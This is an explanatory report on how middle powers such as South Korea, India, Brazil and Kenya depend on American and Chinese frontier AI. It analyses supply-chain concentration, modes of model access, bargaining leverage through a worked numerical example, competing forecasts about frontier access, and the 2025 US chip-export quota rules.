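# Middle powers and access to frontier AI: how other governments set the terms, and what recipient countries can do

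## Which countries depend on foreign AI, and for what

Most countries import their most advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Companies in the United States and China train nearly all of the most capable general-purpose models, the systems behind chatbots, coding assistants and software agents. Businesses, hospitals and ministries elsewhere use those models on terms that foreign companies and governments set. An *access regime* is the set of laws, licences, company policies and informal requests that determine who may use a chip or a model, and on what conditions. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), from the London institute Chatham House, calls dependence on American and Chinese technology unavoidable and looks for ways that smaller countries could gain more say over how they use it. A country's exposure depends on what it buys abroad and from whom.

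### Producers, recipients and middle powers

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A *producer state* hosts companies that develop such models, which in practice means the United States or China. A *recipient state* uses frontier AI but hosts no frontier developer. A *middle power* is a recipient state with enough wealth, market size, industry or diplomatic weight to bargain over the terms of its access. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) draw much the same line between producer states and "dependent states", and add that dependent states rely on producers to varying degrees.

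Scholars of international relations have long used the term "middle power" without agreeing on a definition. They usually consider military and material strength, regional influence, behaviour in international bodies and how a country's own diplomats describe it, but not AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) defines AI middle powers more narrowly, as jurisdictions that host no frontier developer but have a market, regional influence or a body of regulation that gives them some leverage over how companies deploy models. It counts a developer as "frontier" if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold in California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025. France and Canada come closest to this threshold. Mistral AI in Paris and Cohere in Toronto both train and release general-purpose models,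 but outside estimates suggest that neither had crossed it by 30 July 2026.

This definition puts France, a nuclear power with a permanent seat on the UN Security Council, on the same list as Kenya and Peru. Earlier writers on AI had reserved the term "middle power" for the most advanced economies outside the two producers. Schwab and colleagues dropped the wealth requirement because it would have excluded Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the strictest duties on AI providers in the sample, as well as Brazil and Chile, which are legislating ahead of several G7 members. The countries on the list do have in common that none of them can regulate a model at the point where a company builds it. But the list is a poor guide to strength, because one large training run by Mistral would take France off it without adding to the country's chip-making capacity.

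### The supply chain, layer by layer

An AI service depends on a long chain of suppliers. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures how few of them there are at each step with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which competition authorities use to judge mergers. The index squares each supplier's market share, adds up the squares and multiplies by 10,000:

HHI = 10,000 × Σ sᵢ²

A monopoly scores 10,000, two equal suppliers score 5,000 and ten equal suppliers score 1,000. American regulators call a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

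**Chipmaking machines.** The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, so this layer scores 10,000. ASML sells them to a handful of chipmakers, and most recipient states buy nothing directly from this layer. The Netherlands does not have sole control over the layer. US export rules also reach some chipmaking equipment that foreign firms make with American technology, as Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) points out.

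**Chips.** Factories in Taiwan make 92 per cent of leading-edge logic chips, by Akimitsu's figures. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, does about 90 per cent of advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory into a working AI chip. The memory comes from three firms: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. American companies do most of the design. Nvidia's chips provide over 60 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, and Google and Amazon supply much of the remainder. A recipient country buys the finished chips, usually inside servers, and needs US government permission for the sale. The United States could not make these chips alone, however. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* attributes the US lead in advanced chips to manufacturers and single-source suppliers across Asia and Europe.

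The United States hosts 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to Stanford HAI. Data centres are the easiest part of the hardware chain for a recipient country to build at home, since it can offer land, electricity and capital, but the chips still come from abroad.

**Cloud services.** Cloud companies rent out *compute*, the computing power that trains and runs AI models. The three largest providers, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, hold 63 per cent of the market. The market's concentration index is only 1,410, but all three companies are American, and Chatham House describes most nations as almost entirely dependent on US providers. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a 2024 survey by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, who found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the graphics processors (GPUs) that AI needs. They called places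 with chips good enough to train models the "Compute North", places with chips suited only to running them the "Compute South", and the rest the "Compute Desert". Customers in the Compute Desert have to send their data abroad to use a public cloud for AI.

**Models.** The index depends on whether one counts companies or countries. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models, every provider had less than a fifth of usage in July 2026, and the index was about 1,150. Akimitsu also counts 164 frontier models, broadly defined, released in 2025. Chinese organisations released 79 of them and American ones 68, and those two shares alone give an index of about 4,000. For the first seven months of 2026, Akimitsu gets about 5,500, though from only 23 models. A recipient country can therefore choose among a dozen or more companies, but nearly all of them are subject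 to either the American or the Chinese government.

**Applications** are the products people use, such as a bank's fraud checks or a hospital's note-taking software. Local firms can build them, and local governments can easily regulate them, but many stop working when the model they run on does. Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses which had built Anthropic's models into their daily operations had work interrupted mid-task in June 2026, when the company switched those models off in response to a US export-control order.

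The six-layer list is a simplification. Rhodium Group counts eight layers, adding raw materials and energy below the chips, and networks and connected devices between models and applications. A list that starts with chips and ends with software overstates the United States' position because it leaves out China's production of about 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in chips, and its strength in devices and network equipment.

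### How much the two producers hold

According to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, by the Washington think tank CNAS, 90 per cent of the computing power for developing and deploying frontier AI is in the United States and China, and companies in those countries make "virtually all" of the top-ranked models. Woodward and Rogoyski, citing the CNAS index, say those companies make all of the top fifty.

The 90 per cent figure for the combined American and Chinese share of compute may now be somewhat high. It matches a May 2025 estimate by Epoch AI, a research group, which put the American share of GPU cluster performance at about three-quarters and the Chinese share at 15 per cent. Epoch AI's newest count, in *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026), used customs records to trace where AI chips went. It estimated that since 2022 the United States had received 72 per cent of AI compute and China about 10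 per cent, including the chips China makes itself, which leaves about 18 per cent for everyone else. The two estimates measure different things, so the difference between them is weak evidence that compute is spreading out.

Both also count machines by location, but a recipient should care at least as much about who owns them. Epoch AI calculated from records of chip purchases that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. A data centre outside Madrid owned by one of these firms adds to Spain's share in a count by location, but the Spanish government cannot decide who uses it.

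The share of models from outside the United States and China depends on how long the list is. A top-fifty list leaves out competent models from other countries, whereas Akimitsu's list of 164 includes 17. A South Korean government count of "notable" models in 2025, cited by Brookings, has 59 from the United States, 35 from China and eight from South Korea. Some models from other countries are good, but few people seem to choose them when the full range is available. On OpenRouter in July 2026, Chinese open-weight models drew about 66 per cent of activity and American developers about 33 per cent. These figures cover one platform at one moment and are probably not typical of how governments or large firms buy.

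### Three ways to get a model

A trained model consists of *weights*, a very large set of numbers. Whoever holds the weights can run the model on their own machines, so the important question about any arrangement is where the weights are.

With *API access*, the model stays with the developer or its cloud partner, and the customer sends requests over the internet and receives answers. (An API, or application programming interface, is a connection through which one program uses another.) Most recipients use frontier models this way because it requires no hardware and always offers the latest version. The developer can cut off a customer, a region or everyone, and its government can order it to do so.

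*Licensed hosting* means that the developer keeps its rights to the weights but lets someone else run a copy under contract. This gives the customer little protection if the host is a large American cloud company. In June 2026, people who used Anthropic's models through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same time as everyone else. Woodward and Rogoyski explain that this happened because the legal duty fell on the model's supplier, not the platform. A copy on the recipient government's own servers is harder to take away. The developer can end the licence and withhold updates, and the developer's government can block new transfers, but someone in the recipient country would have to shut the copy down unless the developer had built in a remote lock.

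The third way is to download an *open-weight model*, whose developer has published the weights for anyone to run. No one can recall a copy once a user has it, which Rhodium Group gives as one reason for the growing appeal of such models. Chatham House considers relying on foreign open models significantly better for middle powers than relying on closed ones, but warns that it is still a form of dependence. Developers can withhold the next version, and governments can restrict the websites and cloud services that distribute the current one. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise states to keep their own lawfully obtained copies and the machines to run them.

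Getting those machines is a real obstacle. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers in its weights). At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes of memory, far more than any single AI chip holds. A country that downloads Kimi K3 and runs it on a rented American cloud is no longer under Moonshot's control, but the cloud company can still cut it off.

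### Six recipients compared

*Visions of Sovereign AI*, by Brause and Mulani, compares how far twelve countries and blocs control their AI across six parts of the chain, and how well each could keep going after a shock. It rates only the United States and China as fully sovereign. South Korea, the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) are partly sovereign. Israel and Singapore are among those largely dependent on other countries, although Singapore ranks third in the world and Israel ninth on the Global AI Index, a 2024 ranking of national AI capacity that Chatham House reproduces.

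The **Netherlands** owes its position to ASML, whose machines every maker of leading-edge AI chips needs, but a Dutch hospital that wants a frontier model still has to buy it from abroad, just as a Portuguese hospital does. **South Korea** is involved in more parts of the AI supply chain. Two of its companies dominate the memory that AI chips require, and it trains respectable models of its own, though Brookings judges them weaker than the best American and Chinese systems. It still relies on American processors and cloud services.

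The **UAE** publishes the Falcon family of open-weight models but makes none of the critical hardware. It has used its money and energy supplies to secure a framework with the United States for a five-gigawatt data-centre campus. In return, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, it accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. A halt in chip shipments would hurt the UAE more than most countries because so much of its plan consists of data centres it has yet to fill with chips.

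**India** has 11 government-backed AI projects, more than any other country, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). The report also places India among the few countries with working programmes in compute, models and data at once. These programmes rely on foreign chips and some foreign capital.

**Brazil** and **Kenya** are near the end of the AI supply chain, as buyers of models and cloud services. Brazil's influence comes from the size of its market and its rule-making; the national council that oversees its courts issued a resolution on AI in the judiciary in 2025. Kenya is using its geothermal power to attract a data-centre campus with foreign partners, but the hardware and platforms remain foreign. It scores lowest of the twenty jurisdictions in Schwab and colleagues' composite of measures such as economic weight, defence and diplomacy, but it is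 drafting tougher duties for AI providers than many richer states are.

### Living under rules made elsewhere

These six countries have little in common except that others wrote the rules under which they get frontier AI, so they cannot easily predict those rules. The American order of June 2026 came without published criteria and, at first, without exemptions for allies, and most customers' contracts gave them no remedy. Commercial interest gives some protection, since American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad and lose money when they cut customers off. Woodward and Rogoyski make this point, but they also observe that the government's order overrode that commercial interest in June.

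The terms can also extend well beyond AI products. Because a producer state can restore access to some countries before others, it can ask for something in exchange, such as limiting their use of a rival's technology. Brookings describes a draft US State Department letter, which Reuters reported in August 2026, about Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains that Japan, South Korea and the European Union have joined. The draft would bar signatories from also belonging to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. It is undated, and Washington may never send it. But a government that had taken part when the initiative began would at least know whether the condition was real.

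Domestic law fills only part of the gap. A recipient state must govern models "built elsewhere, by companies it cannot license or tax", as Schwab and colleagues put it, and the duties it imposes fall mainly on the local firms, platforms and public bodies that use AI. A health ministry can forbid its hospitals to use a particular model, but it can do very little to make a developer keep supplying one they rely on.

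## What decides a recipient country's bargaining strength

A government that relies on a foreign model can still bargain over the terms. How well it does depends largely on its *outside option*, which is what it would have without a deal. Economists and political scientists had worked out most of this reasoning by 2019, in studies of trade, oil and bank transfers.

### Dependence as a source of power

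In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman sought to explain how Nazi Germany gained so much influence over its smaller neighbours through ordinary commerce. Trade benefits both partners, but one often needs it much more than the other. By the late 1930s Germany took more than half of Bulgaria's exports, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2 per cent of Germany's trade. Either government could have stopped the trade, but only Bulgaria's economy would have suffered badly.

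Hirschman traced a country's power over its trading partner to its ability to interrupt their trade. He thought this power depended on how much the partner gained from the trade, how long and painful it would be to adjust if trade stopped, and how strong the domestic groups were that lived off it and would press their government to give way. A generous deal can therefore weaken the country that accepts it, because that country then has more to lose. Hirschman also devised a measure of how far a country relied on a few trading partners, the forerunner of the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index.

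Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, in *Power and Interdependence* (1977), distinguished two kinds of exposure. *Sensitivity* is the harm an outside event does before a government can change its policies. *Vulnerability* is the harm that remains after the government has done what it can. Two countries that import the same share of their oil are equally sensitive to an embargo, but if one can open its own wells at moderate cost, the other is more vulnerable. Vulnerability usually matters more in a long negotiation, because a threat loses much of its force once the threatened country has adjusted. The American order of June 2026 showed that many businesses were sensitive to losing frontier models, but the US government lifted it too soon for anyone to learn how vulnerable they were.

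Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman extended the argument from pairs of countries to networks in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Most traffic in many global networks passes through a few hubs, because new users gain by joining where others already are. A state with legal authority over a hub, and agencies able to use that authority, can cut others off, which Farrell and Newman called the "chokepoint effect". SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks, disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under American and European pressure. The state can also watch what passes through the hub, which they called the "panopticon effect". The US Treasury did this with SWIFT's records after the attacks of September 2001.

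API access creates both possibilities because every request travels to the developer's servers. The June order was an example of the first. As for the second, developers already study their traffic for their own purposes. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using thousands of accounts to copy its model Claude through millions of exchanges. A government that could compel a developer to hand over such records would learn a good deal about what foreign ministries and companies were working on.

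Producer states also depend on other countries' hubs. *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, an essay on Farrell's newsletter, describes Washington scaling back its own threats so that adversaries would not cripple vital parts of the American economy. A recipient country has bargaining power to the extent that it can threaten similar harm or walk away without losing much.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how an outside option works. Suppose a country gets benefits worth 100 a year from frontier models, and its best alternative, perhaps an open-weight model on its own servers, would give it 70. It will concede at most 30 for access, including both the price and any conditions, such as a promise to avoid Chinese chips, valued in the same units. If serving the country costs the supplier nothing and the two sides split the surplus equally, the supplier gets 15 and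 the country keeps 85.

With an alternative worth 95, the country will concede at most 5, and an equal split gives the supplier 2.5. With an alternative worth 30, the country will concede up to 70, and the supplier gets 35. The frontier model is equally good in each case. A government can therefore improve its terms by spending on an alternative it never expects to use.

The supplier has an outside option too. If it is short of chips and another customer would pay 20 for the same computing time, it will not accept less than 20 from the country whose alternative is worth 70. That leaves a surplus of only 10 to divide, so the price rises from 15 to 25. If the other customer would pay 35, there is no deal, even though nobody has restricted access.

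Now suppose the supplier's government may cut off access. Let *V* be the yearly value of frontier access, *A* the value of the alternative, *P* the total concession, *p* the chance of a cut-off in a given year, and *S* the cost of switching in a hurry. Taking one year at a time, and assuming that the country concedes nothing in a year without access, it should sign only if

(1 − p)(V − P) + p(A − S) ≥ A

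which gives a ceiling on what it should concede:

P ≤ (V − A) − pS / (1 − p)

With a 10 per cent chance of cut-off and a switching cost of 60, the ceiling for the middle country falls from 30 to about 23. For the country with the good alternative, it falls below zero, so that country should decline the frontier model even if it were free. The last column of the table gives the yearly risk of cut-off at which each country should decline a free model.

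| Value of best alternative | Most it will concede if access is secure | Supplier's half of the surplus | Country keeps | Cut-off risk at which free access stops being worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 5 | 2.5 | 97.5 | 8% |
| 70 | 30 | 15 | 85 | 33% |
| 30 | 70 | 35 | 65 | 54% |

The same figures illustrate Keohane and Nye's distinction. In the year of a cut-off, the middle country's benefits drop from 100 to 10, a loss of 90. In later years the loss is 30. A supplier that threatens a sudden cut-off can therefore extract much more in the short run than the alternative's long-run value would suggest. The country can remove most of that threat by keeping its fallback running, so that switching costs 10 instead of 60.

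Revocable access also discourages a country from adapting its economy to the technology. Suppose the middle country could spend 40 on retraining staff and rewriting software, which would raise the value of frontier access by 20 a year for three years but would be useless with the alternative. With secure access at a fixed price, the investment returns 60, so it is worth making. If there is a 25 per cent chance each year of losing access for good, the expected return is about 35, less than the 40 spent, so the country should not invest.

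The country may lose money on its investment even if its access is never cut off. Once it has spent the money, its surplus from a deal is 50 instead of 30, and a supplier that can reopen the terms every year will take half of the increase. The country keeps the other 10 a year, or 30 in all, for an outlay of 40. Economists call this the hold-up problem. The usual remedy is a long contract that the supplier cannot reopen, but a developer cannot make that promise on behalf of its government.

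A country also loses by holding back. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, from the Oxford Martin School, describes states as caught between dependency, in which they adopt American or Chinese systems and risk exploitation, and weakness, in which they limit adoption and fall behind economically and militarily. In the example, the country that declines to invest avoids hold-up but forgoes a gain of 20.

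### Carnegie's four scenarios

The most important number in the example is the gap between *V* and *A*. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) call this gap the *frontier premium*, or how much better the leading systems are than open models and other low-cost substitutes. They combine the premium with the speed of progress at the frontier to describe four possible worlds. The speed is also uncertain. Many leaders of frontier companies believe that models will keep improving predictably as they grow, in which case AI could surpass humans in every field within three to five years. Other researchers are more sceptical, as Segal notes in *The AI Balance of Power*.

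In **Chokepoint World**, progress is fast and the premium is large. One company or a small group builds systems that others cannot easily copy, large amounts of compute bring large gains, and developers learn to stop *distillation*, the training of a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs. The United States keeps its lead in chips and has the means and motive to restrict its best models. American developers and the US government benefit, as do allied agencies that successfully lobby for special access, but most other countries lose. Phillips-Robins and colleagues advise some middle powers to find a position in the frontier supply chain, or another form of mutual dependence, that would make Washington reluctant to cut them off.

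The other three worlds are "Tiered Access", "Transform or Die" and "Adopt for Advantage", which seem to match the remaining combinations in that order. The bargaining arithmetic, supplemented by other writers' work, indicates how countries would fare in each.

In a **Tiered Access** world, progress is slow and the premium is large. The supplier's leverage is nearly as great as in Chokepoint World, but there is time to negotiate. A one-off transfer of weights is also worth more, because a model on a country's own servers keeps its value for longer. Trusted allies do well, and countries that cannot protect a model from theft do badly. The advice in AI Frontiers' essay *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) suits this case. It recommends that a middle power make itself hard to replace and show that it can police leaks by hardening its data centres, enforcing export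 controls and guarding weights.

In **Transform or Die**, progress would be fast and the premium small. Suppliers would have little leverage because good alternatives would soon follow each new model, but countries would be under pressure to keep up with the pace of change. Countries with spare electricity and firms that reorganise quickly would gain most. Countries would lose if they sell work that AI can do cheaply, even with excellent access; AI Frontiers gives the example of low-income countries that have moved into skilled digital services. A government would do best to spend on machines to run models, on retraining, and on defences, because attackers would have the cheap models too.

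In **Adopt for Advantage**, progress is slow and the premium is small, so the gains go to whoever uses ordinary models well. A recipient with steady export revenue can buy what it needs and play suppliers off against each other. Countries that have spent heavily on training their own models are among the likely losers, because those models may be unprofitable even if they are close to the frontier.

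The four worlds are not equally likely. Phillips-Robins and colleagues acknowledge that the axes are linked, because progress that depends on huge amounts of compute would be fast and would favour whoever has the most compute. If so, Chokepoint World deserves more than a quarter of a planner's attention. They recommend leverage over the supply chain because it would be valuable in almost every future and most valuable in the dangerous ones. Otherwise, they advise governments to keep their options open. They warn against waiting for certainty, citing Taiwan's investment in semiconductors in the early 1980s and China's in electric vehicles in the 2010s. But both bets paid off, and we can't tell from them how many similar bets failed.

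A small premium might not be enough to give recipients a choice of suppliers. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) sorts possible futures differently, by whether models become interchangeable and by how much capital a company needs to compete. In one of its four cases, "Brent Crude AI", models are as interchangeable as oil, but only companies on the scale of Exxon can afford to produce them. A country could then switch suppliers without losing quality, but every supplier might still answer to Washington or Beijing. Having an alternative supplier improves a country's bargaining position only if the government that can cut off its current supplier cannot also cut off the alternative.

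### The case that access will narrow

In *Cut Off* (May 2026), Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at Carnegie, argued that recipients were already heading towards something like Chokepoint World. He began with Anthropic's decision in April to offer Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, only to a short list of mostly American companies. OpenAI then limited the release of a similar model. Leicht expected such limits to become normal for reasons of security, compute and politics.

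One security reason to restrict access is the risk of misuse. A model that can find software flaws is useful to criminals, so developers give it to defenders first, and national security agencies may want to see it even earlier. Developers also have a commercial reason to restrict access. They cannot recover their research costs if a rival can copy each model within six months, and copying by distillation requires fairly free access to the model. Leicht therefore expected stricter identity checks and more restrictions by country, whether or not the government demanded them.

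Leicht also argues that a large market does not guarantee a country good treatment, because each answer from a frontier model uses scarce chips. In the worked example, another customer bids for the same computing time. European officials often assume that market size will secure good treatment, as it did with office software, but a software company can supply one more country at almost no cost. Leicht does not expect falling prices to solve the problem. Greater efficiency may make this year's best model cheap next year, but by then there will be a newer and more expensive one.

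The last factor is politics. Once the US government controls access for security reasons, it can use that control for other ends. Leicht describes how a new model might be released. It would go first to American security agencies, then to trusted defenders, then to firms that have passed demanding checks. Everyone else would get only limited products such as chatbots. Unlimited access would come when the next model was already going through the same stages.

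*The AI Divide* (Winter-Levy and Leicht, 2026) argues that countries such as France, India and the United Kingdom depend on decisions made in Washington and Beijing but have few ways to influence them. These countries will suffer AI's harms whether or not they share its benefits. They cannot stockpile AI as they can oil, because each use requires machines that someone else controls. This is less true of downloaded weights than of API access, but the article adds that a model on a national server soon falls behind without updates. Meanwhile, the leaders use compute to build better models, which bring in revenue to buy more compute.

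Winter-Levy and Leicht accept that a cut-off in early 2026 would have done limited damage, because few hospitals, power grids or armies relied on frontier AI. They expect the damage to grow as such systems come to depend on it, which would raise *S* in the example. They cite a British technology deal, which Washington reportedly suspended in December 2025 over food safety standards, as evidence that Washington would use the power to cut off access for unrelated ends.

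A country keeps its bargaining leverage if it supplies something the other side needs continuously, such as maintenance for chipmaking machines. But a country that sells a stock of training data may have nothing left to bargain with afterwards.

Events the following month supported part of Leicht's forecast. The US government restricted foreign access, and did so more abruptly than the staged release he predicted would suggest. But shortly before the order, Anthropic had extended access to Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries, and the government later withdrew its restrictions. So far there is good evidence that Washington can cut off access, but much less evidence that access is steadily becoming scarcer.

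### The case for good-enough models

Others doubt that the frontier premium is large enough to matter for most purposes. *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026), on the British site Wired-Gov, concedes that some military systems need the fastest model available. But it argues that for the great majority of uses, including manufacturing, healthcare and shipping, a model near the frontier is sufficient and widespread use matters at least as much as a small advantage in quality. In the terms of the example, this would mean that most countries have an alternative worth 95.

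*The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian institute oiip, also distinguishes two races. The United States and China are competing in a race where being first may be decisive, but other states can get AI that is sufficient for their strategic needs without building a frontier model. The paper describes a "rubber-band" dynamic in which open models keep being pulled back towards the frontier, "at least for now". According to Axios, one leaderboard in June 2026 put the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 level with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at about a fifth of the cost. But GPT-5.5 was on general sale, and Leicht is mainly concerned with models that are not.

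In *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026), the competition economist Cristina Caffarra rejects the idea that frontier models are at the core of all economic value. Leicht now accepts that Europe has strengths in industrial data and expertise, and he wants Europe to combine them with American models. Caffarra thinks this would lead to further capture. Her objection is hard to dismiss on Hirschman's logic, since a foreign supplier can disrupt more of the economy if factories run on its model. But the objection holds only if European industry can compete without that model.

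Leicht replies that companies compete with rivals and defenders with attackers, so a good model helps little if the other side has a better one. His argument is strong in cybersecurity. In a joint British and American test that Woodward and Rogoyski report, the open-weight model Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious kind of software break-in on any of 41 tasks, while the best closed models achieved it on about twenty on average. His argument is weaker for uses that involve no opponent, such as typing up a hospital's notes.

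Both sides may be right, but about different kinds of work. Suppose that a country gets 80 of its 100 units of benefit from routine tasks and 20 from contested tasks such as cyber defence. If the alternative is 95 per cent as good for routine tasks and 30 per cent as good for contested ones, it is worth 82 units, and the premium for frontier access is 18. Contested tasks account for 14 of those 18 units, although they provide only a fifth of the total benefit. A government in this position should use open or domestic models for routine work, which would limit the damage from a cut-off, and concentrate its bargaining on guaranteed access to the few frontier services it cannot replace.

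The other reason for optimism is that suppliers need the money. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that most frontier developers carry a level of debt, relative to income, that few other industries would tolerate. Companies with that much debt can hardly afford to turn away foreign customers. The US government also has reasons to keep sales going. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, describes America's lead as a narrow and probably shrinking opportunity to influence how AI spreads, and if the government uses that time to restrict access, it leaves customers to its rivals.

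But revenue protects recipients less while chips are scarce, because a developer can then replace a lost foreign customer with a domestic one at little cost. It also gives them little protection against a cut-off ordered by the government, which overrode the developer's commercial interest in June and bears only a small part of the loss.

### Evidence that would separate the two views

Benchmark scores will not settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about how much a given difference in scores matters. The popularity of cheap Chinese models on services such as OpenRouter does not settle it either. It shows that many users will not pay for the best model, but those users' work may not be what determines a country's wealth or security.

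A better test would compare the costs, sales and output of similar firms, some using the newest models and others using models six months older. If the two groups performed alike, the good-enough view would be correct for that industry. The June 2026 cut-off offers a natural experiment of this sort, because firms that relied on Anthropic's two most advanced models lost them overnight, while competitors that used other models kept theirs. For cybersecurity, researchers could compare breaches at organisations that had early access to a restricted model with breaches at similar organisations that did not.

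Leicht's forecast about scarcity can also be checked. If he is right, we should see the delay between a model's first use in the United States and its general release abroad lengthen with each generation. We should also see developers ration foreign customers or raise their prices, even when those customers are willing to pay. If new models continue to go on sale abroad on the same day as in the United States, and developers cut prices to win foreign business, the need for revenue is a stronger force than scarcity.

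The hardest question to settle is whether a small gap today leads to a large one later. In the interview *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, Leicht claims that countries that own frontier AI will pull further and further ahead once it becomes a core economic input. RAND, an American research institute, has modelled the conditions for this, comparing blocs by the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and how much hardware and capital they have built up. The blocs converge in some runs, but in others the gap widens until the followers can no longer close it through policy or competition. In some of those runs, the gap widens because leading AI speeds up further AI progress.

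A government can use a model of this kind to decide what to measure, but not to determine which path the world is on. The good-enough view is safest if followers keep catching up even as AI does more of the research at the leading companies. If catching up starts to take longer, a country whose alternative is worth 95 this year could have one worth 70 a few years later, which would weaken its bargaining position.

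## How access to chips and computing power is set

A country that wants an alternative to foreign-hosted models needs chips to run it on, and American export law covers nearly all the chips it would want to buy. The US government has changed its policy on those sales more than once since the start of 2025. The outgoing Biden administration published a worldwide quota system. The Trump administration dropped it and made deals with individual governments instead. In November 2026, it added a rule on renting chips to Chinese companies.

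### How an American licence reaches a foreign buyer

Suppose a Malaysian company orders servers containing Nvidia chips. A factory in Taiwan makes the chips, another Asian factory builds the servers, and nothing passes through the United States. US law still applies under the *foreign direct product rule*, which covers advanced chips that a foreign factory makes using certain American technology or software, or major equipment derived from either. Nearly every leading chipmaker outside China depends on such tools, so a buyer can't avoid the rule by choosing a non-American factory.

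If the sale needs a licence, the seller applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, and states who will use the chips and for what. The buyer's obligations continue after delivery. Sending the servers on to another country is a *re-export*, and handing them to another user inside Malaysia is an *in-country transfer*. Either can require further permission from BIS, even though the Malaysian company owns the servers.

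Access to chips depends on where a buyer is headquartered as well as where it operates. Since November 2023, supplying advanced chips to a company with a Chinese parent has required a licence wherever the company operates. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) says later rule changes left this requirement in some doubt until BIS confirmed it in guidance of 31 May 2026. According to Quartz (2026), the practical question was whether Chinese AI companies with operations in countries such as Malaysia had been able to obtain high-end processors there.

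American officials also worry about *diversion*, in which chips sold to a permitted buyer end up with a forbidden one. The best-known current case is that of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US authorities suspect of sending Nvidia chips to China. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that Singapore has investigated whether someone made false declarations about servers that went to Malaysia and perhaps onwards. Malaysia has opened its own inquiry. The accusation is unproven, but the case has already made selling chips to the whole region more politically difficult. Megaspeed also rents computing power in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese companies, which is a separate matter because those companies use the chips remotely.

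### The 2025 quota system

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Harithas (2025), writing for the think tank CSIS, noted that export controls had previously focused on China and a few other countries. The new framework set rules for who could import advanced chips, how many they could import, where they could install them and how they had to secure them.

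BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) divided the world into three groups, which commentators called tiers. The top tier consisted of the United States and eighteen partners: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. Companies from these countries could buy chips without limit if they certified that they would follow the rules on re-export and use. The bottom tier, which included China and Russia, faced a presumption of denial. Every other country went into the middle tier, where BIS would presume approval until the country reached its cap and then refuse further sales.

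BIS set the cap in *total processing performance* (TPP), which is roughly a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip when officials drafted the rule, can do 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,824. A middle-tier country's allowance for the three years from 2025 to 2027 was 790 million TPP:

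790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 49,900 chips

The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rounded this to 50,000. The newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so the same allowance would cover fewer than 22,000 of them.

| Limit in the 2025 rule | TPP | In H100s | In B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| One buyer, each year, without a licence | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 750 |
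| Middle-tier country, 2025–27 | 790 million | 49,900 | 21,900 |
| The same country after giving Washington assurances | 1.58 billion | 99,800 | 43,900 |
| One approved company in one country, by 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 | 140,700 |

The leading American companies now build data centres of a gigawatt or more. If each B200-class chip needs about 2.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, a one-gigawatt site holds around 400,000 of them, or 14.4 billion TPP. The basic cap allowed a middle-tier country about one-eighteenth of that over three years, enough to fill a site of about 55 megawatts.

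A country could get more chips than its cap allowed if they belonged to companies that BIS had approved in advance, because those chips did not count towards the cap. An approved company from the top tier could place up to 7 per cent of its AI computing power in any one middle-tier country and 25 per cent in all of them together. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. A company from the middle tier could get its own allowance, shown in the last row of the table, if its government had reached an arrangement with Washington. The rules therefore favoured countries willing to host Microsoft or Amazon over those that wanted their own machines.

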